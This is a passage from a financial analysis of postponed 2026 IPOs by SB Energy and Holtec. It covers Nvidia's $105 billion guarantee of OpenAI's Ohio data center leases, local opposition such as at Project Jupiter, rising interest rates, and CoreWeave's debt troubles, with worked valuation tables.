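| 12% | $146 billion | $112 billion | $121 billion | −$8 billion |

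The values in the last column depend heavily on the rate of return an investor requires. The contracts are worth $62 billion at 6%, but their value is negative at 12%. To value them at $50 billion, an investor has to accept a return of about 6.7%, before accounting for SB Energy's labor costs. That is a low return for shares in a company that has never operated a data center.

Running costs and taxes reduce the value further. If maintenance, staff, insurance and other running costs take a tenth of the rent, the investor who wants 8% loses about $17 billion of the remaining $30 billion. Electricity could reduce the value more, because OpenAI is to make power payments as well as lease payments, and any electricity in the backlog that SB Energy passes on at cost adds nothing to the value of its shares.

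Subtracting interest would count the same cost twice, because the discount rate already includes the cost of all the money tied up in the project, whether it comes from lenders or shareholders. An investor should subtract existing debt, however, because lenders have the first claim on the company's assets. SB Energy owed $4.6 billion at the end of September, or about $2.5 billion after deducting its cash.

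In the company's favor, it already earns money from solar farms and batteries, may win more tenants, and will still own its data centers when the leases end. Income from the data centers after that point has to be heavily discounted, since a dollar received in 2050 is worth about ten cents today at a 10% discount rate. New tenants could add much more value, but a fund that pays for them in advance is relying on contracts nobody has signed.

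At $5 billion, the IPO would have paid for less than 3% of SB Energy's planned construction. The company has to borrow most of the rest or sell more shares later, which would reduce the first buyers' stake in the company. Its borrowing costs therefore matter more to its prospects than the exact sum the IPO raises.

### What could stop the rent

The Ohio site needs about 10 gigawatts of power, nearly all of it from gas plants that have not been built. SB Energy says in its prospectus that it does not expect to own or run these plants. Another SoftBank affiliate is developing them, but had not financed them or signed the contracts for them when SB Energy filed. Latitude Media found the company's wording deliberately vague and thought it unlikely that PJM, the regional grid operator, could supply the whole site instead.

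OpenAI expects the first 0.8 gigawatts in 2028, largely over existing lines of AEP, the local utility. That is a tenth of the site's planned capacity, and the rest depends on new power plants and transmission lines. Even if no tenant left, the investor who wants 8% would lose another $12 billion if all the rent in the calculation above started one year late while construction spending stayed on schedule. SB Energy also lists long waits for power equipment and spreading opposition to data centers among its risks.

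The tenant, OpenAI, does not make a profit and has no investment-grade credit rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. OpenAI may also be able to end its leases early. Nvidia's guarantee for the site ends if OpenAI terminates a lease under that lease's own terms, which implies that the leases include such terms. The backlog can't be treated as certain without knowing when OpenAI may leave and what it would have to pay.

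### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that it would support the financing of the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, which OpenAI will rent for 20 years. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* gives Nvidia's reasons. Large cloud companies can borrow cheaply because lenders trust them to pay rent for decades. AI developers such as OpenAI are growing too fast for their finances to earn the same trust, so they struggle to secure sites on their own.

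Nvidia backs OpenAI's leases with a residual value guarantee. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or stops paying, Nvidia covers part of the owner's loss. Nvidia (2026) set out the main terms in its quarterly report. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion and covers defined portions of the lease and power payments, not the whole cost of the site. It takes effect for each building when that building's lease begins, and the amount should fall as OpenAI pays its rent. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

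This guarantee is far larger than anything Nvidia had guaranteed before. Its other guarantees for data center leases total $3.5 billion. Nvidia had considered an even larger guarantee for Ohio, of about $250 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). When reports of that figure appeared in July, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day.

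The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. SB Energy would then rely on OpenAI alone for up to 20 years per building, and OpenAI's credit could worsen by 2045 even if its rating is good in 2030.

### Who loses if OpenAI cannot pay

The answer depends on when OpenAI stops paying and which building is involved.

Nvidia owes nothing on an unfinished building, because the guarantee for it has not begun. SB Energy has to find another tenant or bear the loss. Its shareholders lose first, and lenders lose if the company cannot repay them. Investors who buy shares in the IPO are most exposed during this period, which had not started in Ohio by November.

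If the building is finished and is part of the first 4.25 gigawatts, SB Energy must try to rent it out again at the same price or, if that fails, to sell it. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* describes this order and adds that Nvidia can choose to take over the lease itself, force a new lease or a sale, let the lease end, or wait up to a year while it covers project costs. Nvidia then pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the new lease or sale brings in.

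In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's remaining rent on a building is worth $13 billion, the guaranteed minimum is $10 billion, and a new tenant's rent is worth only $7 billion. Nvidia pays $3 billion to make up the minimum, and SB Energy loses the $3 billion difference between OpenAI's rent and the minimum. If the new tenant's rent is worth $10 billion or more, Nvidia pays nothing.

OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia for anything it pays out. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that this promise is weak because it comes due only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent, and so has shown that it lacks the money.

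Nvidia has only an option to extend its support to the other 3.75 gigawatts or so in Ohio, and its guarantee does not cover the Texas sites. More than half of SB Energy's leased capacity therefore has no guarantee from Nvidia, and shareholders and lenders depend directly on the tenants for that capacity.

The guarantee probably does more for lenders than for shareholders. SB Energy's estimates imply an average construction cost of about $20 billion per gigawatt, or $84 billion for the 4.25 gigawatts, which is below the guarantee's $105 billion limit. If the guaranteed minimum values are close to the construction cost, lenders could recover most of their money after a default while shareholders lost the profit they had paid for. State of AI noted that Nvidia's August disclosure gave the overall limit but not the minimum values, which matter more. The guarantee could make SB Energy's bonds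 attractive and still leave investors unwilling to buy its shares at $50 billion.

### Money that passes between the same companies

Nvidia will acquire $3 billion of SB Energy shares in two transactions, both separate from the IPO itself, according to Quartr's summary of the filing. It will buy $1.5 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the IPO and get another $1.5 billion under a prepaid forward, a contract in which the buyer pays first and receives the shares later. This is why some reports give the figure as $1.5 billion and others as $3 billion. Nvidia's August announcement mentioned an investment of $1.5 billion "now", which probably meant the prepaid contract.

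OpenAI is an investor in SB Energy as well as a tenant. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it and SoftBank would invest $1 billion in the company, which would also become a major customer of OpenAI. The investment firm Ares supplied another $800 million in preferred equity, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares.

| From | To | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and OpenAI | SB Energy | A $1 billion investment |
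| OpenAI | SB Energy | Rent for about 8.75 gigawatts, once the buildings open |
| SB Energy | OpenAI | Warrants, worth $5.5 billion at the end of June |
| SB Energy | OpenAI | At least $50 million for software and services through 2028 |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | $3 billion for shares, and a guarantee of up to $105 billion |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Payment for the chips used in Ohio |

The warrants are effectively a discount on OpenAI's rent, because they return part of it as equity in SB Energy. SB Energy will subtract the cost of the warrants from its lease revenue over the life of the leases.

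Axios (2026) described SB Energy as "awash in a sea of circular financing". The term commonly refers to suppliers funding their own customers. Nvidia rejects it. The company answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease", and argued that other tenants could use the site because so many companies run their software on Nvidia's chips.

Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* gives the more favorable account. Lenders know how to value land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, but not a young tenant's promise to pay. Nvidia has taken on that risk, so lenders can finance the rest. If this lowers the required return from 8% to 6%, the calculation above shows that the contracts' value after construction roughly doubles, from $30 billion to $62 billion. Nvidia also has a good commercial reason to take the risk, because it expects each generation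 of chips at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, and the buildings should outlast several generations.

Nvidia's $3 billion and the $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank equal about 1% of the $430 billion in rent, so the usual complaint about circular financing, that the same money just moves in a circle, is weak here. OpenAI has to get the rent from its customers or from new investors. Hong calls the Ohio project a test of whether AI can bring in enough outside revenue to justify what the industry is spending on itself.

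The objection that all the protections could fail together is harder to answer. State of AI argues that OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI computing is falling, which would also be the worst time to find a new tenant for several gigawatts in rural Ohio. Nobody has ever had to re-let an AI site of this size. Nvidia could surely afford the guarantee today, since $105 billion is less than two quarters of its profit at the rate for the three months to July. But 93% of its revenue in those months came from data centers, so a collapse in AI spending large enough to ruin OpenAI would hurt Nvidia at the same time. It would also hurt SoftBank, which is an investor in OpenAI and SB Energy's main owner.

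The arrangements lower the cost of borrowing but also expose more companies to the same bad event. For a lender with a claim on Nvidia, the first effect may well outweigh the second. A shareholder in SB Energy gets less protection and has a better reason to ask for a lower price.

### From September to December

SB Energy's prospectus of 1 September gave no price range or number of shares. Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that investors had turned down the company's price range. They must have done so in informal talks, which US rules let a company hold with large investors before its roadshow begins. SB Energy therefore learned of the disagreement earlier than Oura did, and could postpone the offering before publicly opening an order book.

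Investors' doubts may not have been the only reason SB Energy missed September. The SEC's review was still going on late in the month. 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 23 September that the roadshow would begin once the review ended. SB Energy could therefore hardly have finished the roadshow by the end of the month, even with eager buyers.

SB Energy did not go public in October either, and by the 22nd it was considering December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. By then higher interest rates had reduced the present value of rent due years later, which would have pushed investors towards the lower rows of the table above.

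SB Energy has more to lose from waiting than Oura does. At the end of September it had $997 million of cash it was free to spend and $1.2 billion of debt due within a year. Nvidia's private placement is meant to close with the IPO, so delaying the IPO probably delays the placement too. Some of OpenAI's warrants also unlock only when SB Energy sets its IPO price.

In early December SB Energy had not withdrawn its registration statement or set a date for its IPO. Its update of 19 November added accounts to the end of September. Under SEC rules, these should stay recent enough for an IPO until about the middle of February. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* lists the IPO as filed, with no price range.

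## Holtec and local opposition to data centers

When Holtec postponed its IPO, its founder and chief executive, Kris Singh, blamed the market's turn against data centers, even though Holtec, unlike SB Energy, was profitable, had been in business for 40 years, and worked in nuclear power rather than data centers.

### Current income and future reactors

Most of Holtec's roughly 4,150 employees work on storing spent nuclear fuel, dismantling closed power stations, and making components for reactors that other companies run. Holtec also has two newer projects at the Palisades site in Michigan, which it owns.

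| Business | State in September 2026 | Dependence on new data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel, dismantling, components and services | Earning revenue | Low |
| Palisades, an existing 800-megawatt reactor | Loading fuel for a restart | Low at first, because the power already has a buyer |
| SMR-300, a small modular reactor | Early site work for the first two units | High, because later orders depend on growing demand for power |

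Holtec took in $560 million in the 12 months to June 2026, according to Renaissance Capital. Nearly all of it must have come from the first row of the table, because Palisades was not yet running, and Canary Media reported that the plant's contract to sell power to the local grid starts only in 2027. The SMR-300 is further off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had cleared only some early site work, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in July that Holtec ranked behind NuScale, GE Hitachi and other developers in seeking government approval.

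Holtec sought a valuation of about $10 billion, or 18 times its yearly revenue. *Holtec suspends IPO plans* (Tracey, 2026) reports net income of $205.6 million on revenue of $269.9 million for the first half of 2026, which would make the price about 24 times annual profit. That multiple may make Holtec look cheaper than it was. An engineering company rarely keeps 76% of its revenue as profit, so part of the profit probably came from outside Holtec's ordinary business and may not recur. Buyers at $10 billion would have been paying largely for reactors that Holtec had yet to build.

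That led many funds to see Holtec as an AI investment, a view the company had encouraged. In its prospectus, Holtec said it expected to benefit from a "surge" in demand for electricity, partly from data centers. It listed a pullback in power demand from AI among its risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Camden’s Holtec hopes to raise $750 million in an IPO* (2026). It planned to spend the proceeds on small reactors, fuel storage and new markets, so most of the new shareholders' money would have gone into the speculative side of the company.

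Other companies had also made investors wary of small reactors. In *Holtec Is The Real Deal*, Bryce contrasted Holtec with Hadron Energy, a startup that went public in May by merging with a listed shell company. Hadron had not begun serious talks with the NRC or started on a prototype, and Bryce called it "little more than a business plan". He counted eight listed companies that develop only small reactors, together worth about $21 billion. At $10 billion, Holtec would have been worth nearly half as much as all eight combined.

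### The postponement on 16 September

Holtec opened its roadshow on 8 September, offering 50 million shares at $15 to $18 each. The sale would have raised $750 million to $900 million, less than half the $2 billion that Renaissance Capital had estimated before Holtec set its terms. Holtec stopped the offering eight days later, in the week it had planned to complete the sale. Unlike SB Energy, it had already presented a price range to investors in a public roadshow.

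The company cited market conditions and otherwise said only that it would keep evaluating the timing. Speaking to the Financial Times the same day, Singh blamed the market's sharp turn against data centers over the previous few weeks, which he called "a perfect storm". He said investors connected Holtec with data centers "rightly or wrongly". nuclear-news reposted his remarks in *Huge nuclear energy initial public offering put on hold amid economic concerns* (2026).

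Tracey adds two reasons that Singh had less cause to mention. Investors had seen other new nuclear stocks fall, and some institutions disliked the voting rights. Singh, who turns 80 in 2027, held shares with ten votes each and would have had 99% of the vote. Funds that bought shares would have had almost no say if the reactor program went badly.

Four days after the postponement, Holtec disclosed that a fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, had tilted while workers were loading the reactor at Palisades. *Holtec Postponed Its IPO* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that Holtec paused the loading to prepare a retrieval plan, which needs the NRC's approval. If the IPO had gone ahead on schedule, investors would have learned of the problem within days of buying shares. The timing does not show that Holtec postponed the IPO because of the problem.

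Holtec kept its registration statement on file, and Tracey thought it could try again in three to six months.

### Other reactor companies' shares

*Holtec Scraps $900M IPO* (Prior, 2026) reports that shares in Oklo and NuScale, two listed developers of small reactors, fell that week along with other stocks linked to data centers. This fits Singh's account but doesn't prove it, because Prior was writing two days after Holtec stopped its IPO, and the news may itself have pushed the shares down.

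By 21 September, the fuel maker Standard Nuclear traded more than 20% below its July IPO price, and the reactor developer X-Energy traded nearly 37% below its April debut price. A fund manager who wanted a nuclear stock could buy either one for much less than earlier buyers had paid, so Holtec had to offer something better or charge less.

These losses began well before the turn that Singh dated to the past few weeks. Investors may have been losing patience with nuclear companies in particular, because many were years away from revenue. Even so, Westinghouse, which hopes to build up to ten large reactors, had recently filed for an IPO.

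### How opposition could lower a share price

The New York Times blamed public opposition instead. Protesters do not set share prices, so its explanation needs a chain of events:

1. Residents object to a data center. An official refuses a permit, or a local or state government passes a moratorium, a temporary ban on new sites.
2. The data center opens late or not at all, although the developer has already spent money on land, design and equipment.
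3. The tenant's rent starts late, and so do the power supplier's sales to the site.
4. Lenders worry about repayment and ask for more interest. Shareholders want a higher return too, so they offer less for the shares.
5. Investors who have seen one site stopped expect trouble at others, and they lower their offers for companies that have had no dispute.

Small changes at each step can add up. Suppose a developer has to spend $100 million today on a data center that will be worth $150 million when it opens.

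| Situation | Value today | Gain after spending $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Opens in two years, investors want 10% a year | $124 million | $24 million |
| Opens in three years | $113 million | $13 million |
| Opens in three years, investors want 12% | $107 million | $7 million |
| The same, with a 5% chance that it never opens and is worth nothing | $101 million | $1 million |

The delay reduces the site's value by less than a fifth but eliminates almost all of the developer's gain. The share price of a company with many unbuilt sites is therefore more sensitive to delays than the value of the sites.

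Local opposition can also help some companies. If new data centers become harder to build, tenants will pay more for finished ones, and developers that already have permits gain an advantage over those still applying. So if the Times's explanation is right, companies with working sites should do better than companies with only plans, rather than everything connected to data centers falling.

Local opposition to data centers could affect Holtec's reactor sales only indirectly. Protests would have to stop enough data centers for utilities to expect less demand and order fewer reactors for the next decade. This would not affect Holtec's work on spent fuel, and a contract already covers the power from Palisades.

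### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is the best place to look for these steps in real prices. It is a 1,400-acre data center campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that the software and cloud company Oracle has agreed to rent as part of Stargate, the building program led by OpenAI and SoftBank. In November 2025, about 20 banks lent roughly $18 billion for construction and planned to sell much of the debt to other investors, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025).

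Local groups objected to the project's likely effects on water and air. The first design relied on 2.2 gigawatts of gas turbines. In April 2026 the developers applied to replace them with fuel cells, which Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026) said would be cleaner and use less water. Fuel cells of this kind normally run on natural gas too, so the new design probably still needed a pipeline. The state land office rejected an application to build one to the site. Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, reports that the land commissioner rejected part of the plans that summer, which delayed the project.

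By mid-September the banks were struggling to sell the loan. They quoted it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 金融界's *硅谷巨头被曝180亿贷款危机，AI泡沫要破了？* (2026). At those prices, the paper loss on the full $18 billion was $1.6 billion to $2 billion.

If a loan pays 7% interest and comes due in four years, an investor who buys it at 90 cents on the dollar and is repaid in full earns about 10.2% a year. That is roughly three percentage points more than the original lenders required. The actual loan's terms may differ, but the effect on shares would be severe. In the SB Energy calculation above, raising the required return from 8% to 10% cut the value of the contracts after construction from $30 billion to $8 billion.

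Local opposition probably accounts for less than half of the discount, although nobody has published a breakdown. 金融界 attributes the stalled sale to Oracle's growing debt and weakening credit, and describes the pipeline and the protests as further complications. S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk, in July. A worried lender would want a discount on any project that relied on Oracle's rent, even in a county that welcomed it. The quotes are also only a rough measure, because the banks had found too few buyers to test them.

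On 24 September, news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause that protects a party when events outside its control interfere. According to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if the campus missed its planned 2028 opening, but denied that it was leaving the project. Oracle also said the project was on schedule.

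A delay that threatens the rent is the third step in the chain above, and bond investors reacted to this one within hours. They demanded more interest on debt for data centers that Oracle was to rent, though part of that increase had reversed by the end of the day. The cost of insuring Oracle's own debt also rose. One fund manager told Peck that a tenant would not want to pay rent on a project that doesn't exist yet. Peck argued that investors in the big cloud companies' bonds could take some comfort from these companies' ability to back away from data center commitments. The higher insurance cost suggests that investors were worried about Oracle as well as the site, since Oracle's bonds should otherwise have benefited from that ability.

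Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that crews were working on the campus in October, but construction of its power plant had not begun because the state still had not decided on an air permit. In early November, an unnamed seller offered about $500 million of data center loans, including some tied to a Stargate site where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, according to Ehsan (2026) in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*.

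### Moratoriums and the November elections

The obstacles in New Mexico were the land commissioner's refusal and the air permit that regulators had not yet granted, rather than a statewide moratorium.

Claims about other states are much weaker. *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* (Scott, 20 November 2026) reported that the governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had each called for a moratorium on new data centers. Scott did not name them or quote any speech or policy document, so the claim remains unconfirmed. If true, it matters a good deal to SB Energy, whose leased sites are all in Texas and Ohio.

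A governor-elect who calls for a moratorium cannot order one before taking office, and a lasting ban may need the legislature. A call made after the elections also cannot explain a decision made in September. Investors may have listened to the candidates during the campaign and feared what they would do, but showing this would require evidence from before the postponements, such as a fund manager who turned down shares because of a candidate's promise.

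### Did opposition stop the September IPOs?

The main problem with the Times's explanation is timing. Local opposition had been building for a year or more, so it cannot by itself explain why investors balked in September. People in New Mexico had been fighting Project Jupiter since at least 2025, but the banks still lent $18 billion. Energy companies then raised record sums in US IPOs in the first half of 2026.

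It could do so if something had recently made the opposition more costly. The land commissioner's decision is the best candidate, because it showed that a state official could hold up a project with $18 billion of loans and a large tenant. The Financial Times published the loan's price only after Holtec had stopped, and Oracle's notice became public a week after that. But the banks had been offering the loan privately, so some large investors probably knew about the trouble earlier. It is not publicly known whether any of them also turned down Holtec or SB Energy.

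Singh's explanation is somewhat suspect, because a chief executive would rather blame the market than the price or his own voting power. But he could have blamed local opposition just as easily, and he talked to the Financial Times about market sentiment, which is mild evidence against the Times's explanation in Holtec's case. The high price, the voting rights and the losses on other nuclear stocks are enough to explain the postponement without opposition to data centers.

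SB Energy fits the explanation better. It had not started building in Ohio and listed spreading opposition among its risks. A fund could reasonably have asked for a lower price on those grounds, but it could also have done so because interest rates were rising.

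## Interest rates, CoreWeave's debt and the wider IPO market

Interest rates affect every company that wants to sell shares, while protests delay only particular data centers. Investors can lend to the US government instead, so when government bonds pay more, they expect a better return from shares. A company cannot raise its future profits at will, so it has to accept a lower price for its shares. Higher rates might therefore explain why businesses as different as SB Energy, a ring maker and a home insurer all postponed their IPOs within weeks of each other.

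### Distant income and heavy debt

Investors who want a higher return discount future payments more for each year of waiting, so the payments furthest in the future lose the most value. The table shows what a future $1 billion payment is worth today to investors who want a return of 8% or 10% a year.

| When the $1 billion arrives | Value at 8% | Value at 10% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | $926 million | $909 million | 2% |
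| In 10 years | $463 million | $386 million | 17% |
| In 20 years | $215 million | $149 million | 31% |

A company that earns $1 billion at the end of each year for 20 years is worth $9.82 billion at a discount rate of 8% and $8.51 billion at 10%, a fall of 13%.

Now suppose the company owes $6.87 billion. This calculation counts the debt at face value, the amount the company has to repay, which stays the same when rates rise. Shareholders own whatever is left after the debt, so the value of their shares falls 44%, from $2.95 billion to $1.64 billion, even though the business earns the same as before.

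A company that is still building is in a worse position. At a rate of 10%, the whole company is worth less than its debt if the same income starts three years later.

| Company | Value of shares at 8% | Value of shares at 10% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning now, no debt | $9.82 billion | $8.51 billion | 13% |
| Earning now, owes $6.87 billion | $2.95 billion | $1.64 billion | 44% |
| Earning in three years, owes $6.87 billion | $0.92 billion | Nothing left after the debt | 100% |

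In practice the shares in the last row would keep a small value, because rates might fall again before the debt comes due.

Counting debt at face value overstates some companies' losses. A company that has borrowed at a fixed 6% for 20 years gains when new loans cost 8%, because it keeps paying the old rate. But a company that has to repay its loans soon, or needs to borrow much more, benefits little. Data center builders are mostly in that position, so face value is reasonably accurate for them.

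### What the Federal Reserve did

On 16 September, the day Holtec stopped its IPO, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%. This was its first increase since 2023 (Revell, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*). The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that prices had probably risen about 3.6% in the year to August, well above the 2% target. The median forecast among Fed officials was for a rate of 4.1% at the end of the year, which implied one more increase (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*).

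The increase can't have surprised investors much. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that markets had already put high odds on it. Yields on two- to ten-year Treasuries, the US government's bonds, had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the previous meeting in late July. Raising the required return in the example from 8% to 8.35% lowers the value of the indebted company's shares by about 8.5%. Holtec's price range was wide enough to cover a loss of that size, since its bottom was 17% below its top. Rates alone therefore seem a weak explanation for Holtec's decision, although its unbuilt reactors may be more sensitive to rates than the company in the example.

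Long-term yields affect data center financing more than the Fed's rate does, since that rate applies to overnight loans between banks. The ten-year Treasury yield kept climbing after the Fed's September meeting and peaked in early October.

| Date in 2026 | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|
| 27 February | 3.96% |
| 5 October | 5.31% |
| 21 October | 5.13% |
| End of October | 4.93% |
| 13 November | 5.15% |
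| 20 November | 4.92% |

Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 4.919%* (2026) gives the end-October level and the February and early October figures, which were the low and high of the previous 52 weeks. EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.23 percentage point in week* (2026) gives the others. By 3 December the 10-year Treasury yield was back at 5.06%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026).

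Between February and October the yield rose by 1.35 percentage points. If investors had added the full increase to the 8% return they wanted from the example company, its shares would have lost 31% of their value. An owner who set a target valuation early in the year would have had to cut it deeply by October to offer buyers the same return above the yield.

The Fed held its rate steady on 28 October, by ten votes to two. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh said that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since September and that investors were becoming "somewhat more discerning". Companies that had postponed their IPOs in the hope of lower rates got little encouragement from the minutes. Almost all officials thought further increases might be appropriate in the coming months, and two suggested that the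 next one might have to be larger than a quarter point, as International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026) also reported.

### Whether AI investors care about interest rates

At his October news conference, Warsh rejected some investors' argument that AI promises such large returns that another percentage point or two of interest makes no difference. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he said, pointing to widening credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026) adds that higher rates can affect which projects get funded even when they do not stop companies from investing in AI.

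Both sides may be right about different companies. Suppose an investor can put $100 into either of two projects that pay out after five years. An AI developer is expected to return $500, and a data center with a fixed rent is expected to return $150. Discounted at 8% a year, those payments are worth $340 and $102 today, both more than the $100 invested. At 10%, they are worth $310 and $93, so the developer is still an excellent investment, but the data center is worth less than the investor put in.

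Higher rates could therefore produce the pattern Goswami described, with strong demand for companies close to AI and weak demand further down the chain, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. Companies further down the chain tend to have fixed contracts, thin margins and large construction bills, so investors may turn down their shares because of higher borrowing costs while still expecting every data center to find a tenant.

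The AI industry also helped push rates up. In the September minutes, the official who reports on markets said that commentators partly blamed higher Treasury yields on heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure, which competes with the government for investors' money. The official also said that the large cloud companies were paying wide spreads on their AI debt because they were selling so much of it for such long terms. *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (中财网, 2026) reports that by October many Fed officials thought AI construction was raising the prices of technology goods. So when a data center company blames interest rates for its postponement, its own industry's borrowing is partly responsible for those rates.

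### CoreWeave's October

CoreWeave, the largest of the AI cloud companies, went public in March 2025 and often borrows to buy its Nvidia chips. By October 2026 it owed around $50 billion, and analysts expected it to lose $2.13 billion that year on revenue of nearly $13 billion, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). In August it had raised its planned capital spending for the year by $4 billion, to between $35 billion and $39 billion. That is almost three times its expected revenue, so CoreWeave has to keep borrowing or sell more shares to pay for its growth.

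CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on Wednesday 14 October. Shares of Oracle and other AI cloud companies also fell (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). CoreWeave's shares dropped another 6% before the market opened the next morning. The yield on bonds it had sold in April, due in 2031, rose above 16%.

As with the Project Jupiter loan, buyers got a higher yield by paying less than face value. CoreWeave does not pay that higher yield on bonds it has already sold, but it may have to offer a similar yield on new ones. If it borrowed $10 billion at 16% instead of 10%, it would pay an extra $600 million in interest a year, more than a quarter of its expected loss. Loans secured on chips or customer contracts may cost less.

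Reuters linked the selling to doubts that had grown over the previous days about whether the industry could sustain a data center boom that relies on so much debt. Critics said AI cloud companies were vulnerable to any slowdown in demand and would have to spend heavily again as new chips made their old ones less valuable. Investors in data center debt had been nervous for at least three weeks, since news of Oracle's notice over Project Jupiter.

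KSL reported that rising interest rates had helped fuel the selling. Higher rates may have weakened CoreWeave over the year, but they do not explain the fall in mid-October. The ten-year Treasury yield peaked on 5 October and had fallen by the 21st, while investors were demanding much more interest from CoreWeave. The difference between CoreWeave's yield and the government's, about 11 percentage points, mostly compensated investors for the risk that CoreWeave would not repay.

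### How likely investors thought a default was

In mid-October, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default through a credit default swap cost about 10% of the insured amount per year. Reuters put the implied chance of a default within five years at nearly 63%, up from about 30% a year earlier.

That percentage rests on an assumption about how much lenders would recover. A common approximation divides the yearly cost of insurance by the share of the money that lenders would lose, and treats the result as the yearly risk of default. If lenders would get half their money back, the chance of default over five years is

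1 − e^(−0.10 × 5 / 0.5) ≈ 63%.

If they would get nothing back, the same insurance price implies only a 39% chance of default, because each default would cost the insurer twice as much. The price also includes compensation for bearing the risk, so the true chance of default is probably lower than either calculation suggests. Even so, the change over the year shows how far confidence had fallen.

CoreWeave's chief executive responded by pointing to its strong backlog of signed deals, but the shares and bonds kept falling. The backlog addresses fears that demand has already dried up. It is less reassuring to lenders, because CoreWeave has to buy chips before it can collect most of that revenue, and its customers have to remain able to pay. SB Energy's backlog drew the same objection.

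The losses extended beyond indebted companies. By 15 October, the companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip stocks, had lost more than $1.6 trillion in market value. Chipmakers are near the top of the AI supply chain, so Goswami's description of the chain as strong at the top and fragile further down was less accurate than it had been three weeks earlier.

### Short sellers

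Some funds profited from the fall by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less before returning them. A fund that sells a borrowed share at $100 and buys it back at $85 keeps $15, minus the borrowing fee. Until the fund buys the share back, the profit is unrealized and disappears if the price recovers.

Short sellers made a paper profit of about $806 million on CoreWeave on 14 October, according to the data company ORTEX, cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave shorts collected $806 million in paper profit in a single day* (2026). The shares fell 15.5%, so short sellers had borrowed and sold shares worth about $5.2 billion at the previous day's price.

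By 23 October, short sellers had made about $6 billion in paper profits that month on CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Applied Digital and Core Scientific. 金融界's *空头围猎新云股！Nebius(NBIS.US)等五家公司被卖空约170亿美元，空头本月浮盈60亿* (2026) puts the total value of the shares sold short at about $17 billion. Short sellers had borrowed between 20% and 26% of each company's freely traded shares, and borrowing fees were still low, so little stopped other funds from shorting them too.

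Nearly half of the profit, $2.94 billion, came from Nebius. Short sellers were still down $3.33 billion on Nebius for the year, so they had lost more than $6 billion on it by the end of September. Funds that bet against AI cloud companies too early lost heavily, and the October profits point to a sudden change in prices more than to long-held foresight.

Short positions also overstate how many funds expected these companies to fail. Several of the five have sold convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. Funds that buy these bonds often short the shares to protect themselves against a fall, and may have no view on the company. ORTEX's figures measure short sellers' gains, so they don't show how much of the fall short selling caused.

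### How CoreWeave's price affects a new issuer's

Fund managers often value a new company by comparing it with similar listed ones. Suppose a listed AI cloud company has yearly revenue of $10 billion, debts of $30 billion and shares worth $30 billion. Adding the debts and shares values the whole business at $60 billion, or six times its revenue. A smaller company with revenue of $1 billion and debts of $4 billion wants to go public. At six times revenue it is worth $6 billion, which leaves $2 billion for its shares after subtracting the debts.

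If the listed company's shares fall by 30%, to $21 billion, its business is worth $51 billion, or 5.1 times revenue. At the same multiple, the smaller company's business is worth $5.1 billion and its shares $1.1 billion. The smaller company's shares lose 45% of their value before it has sold any, because it has more debt for its size than the listed company.

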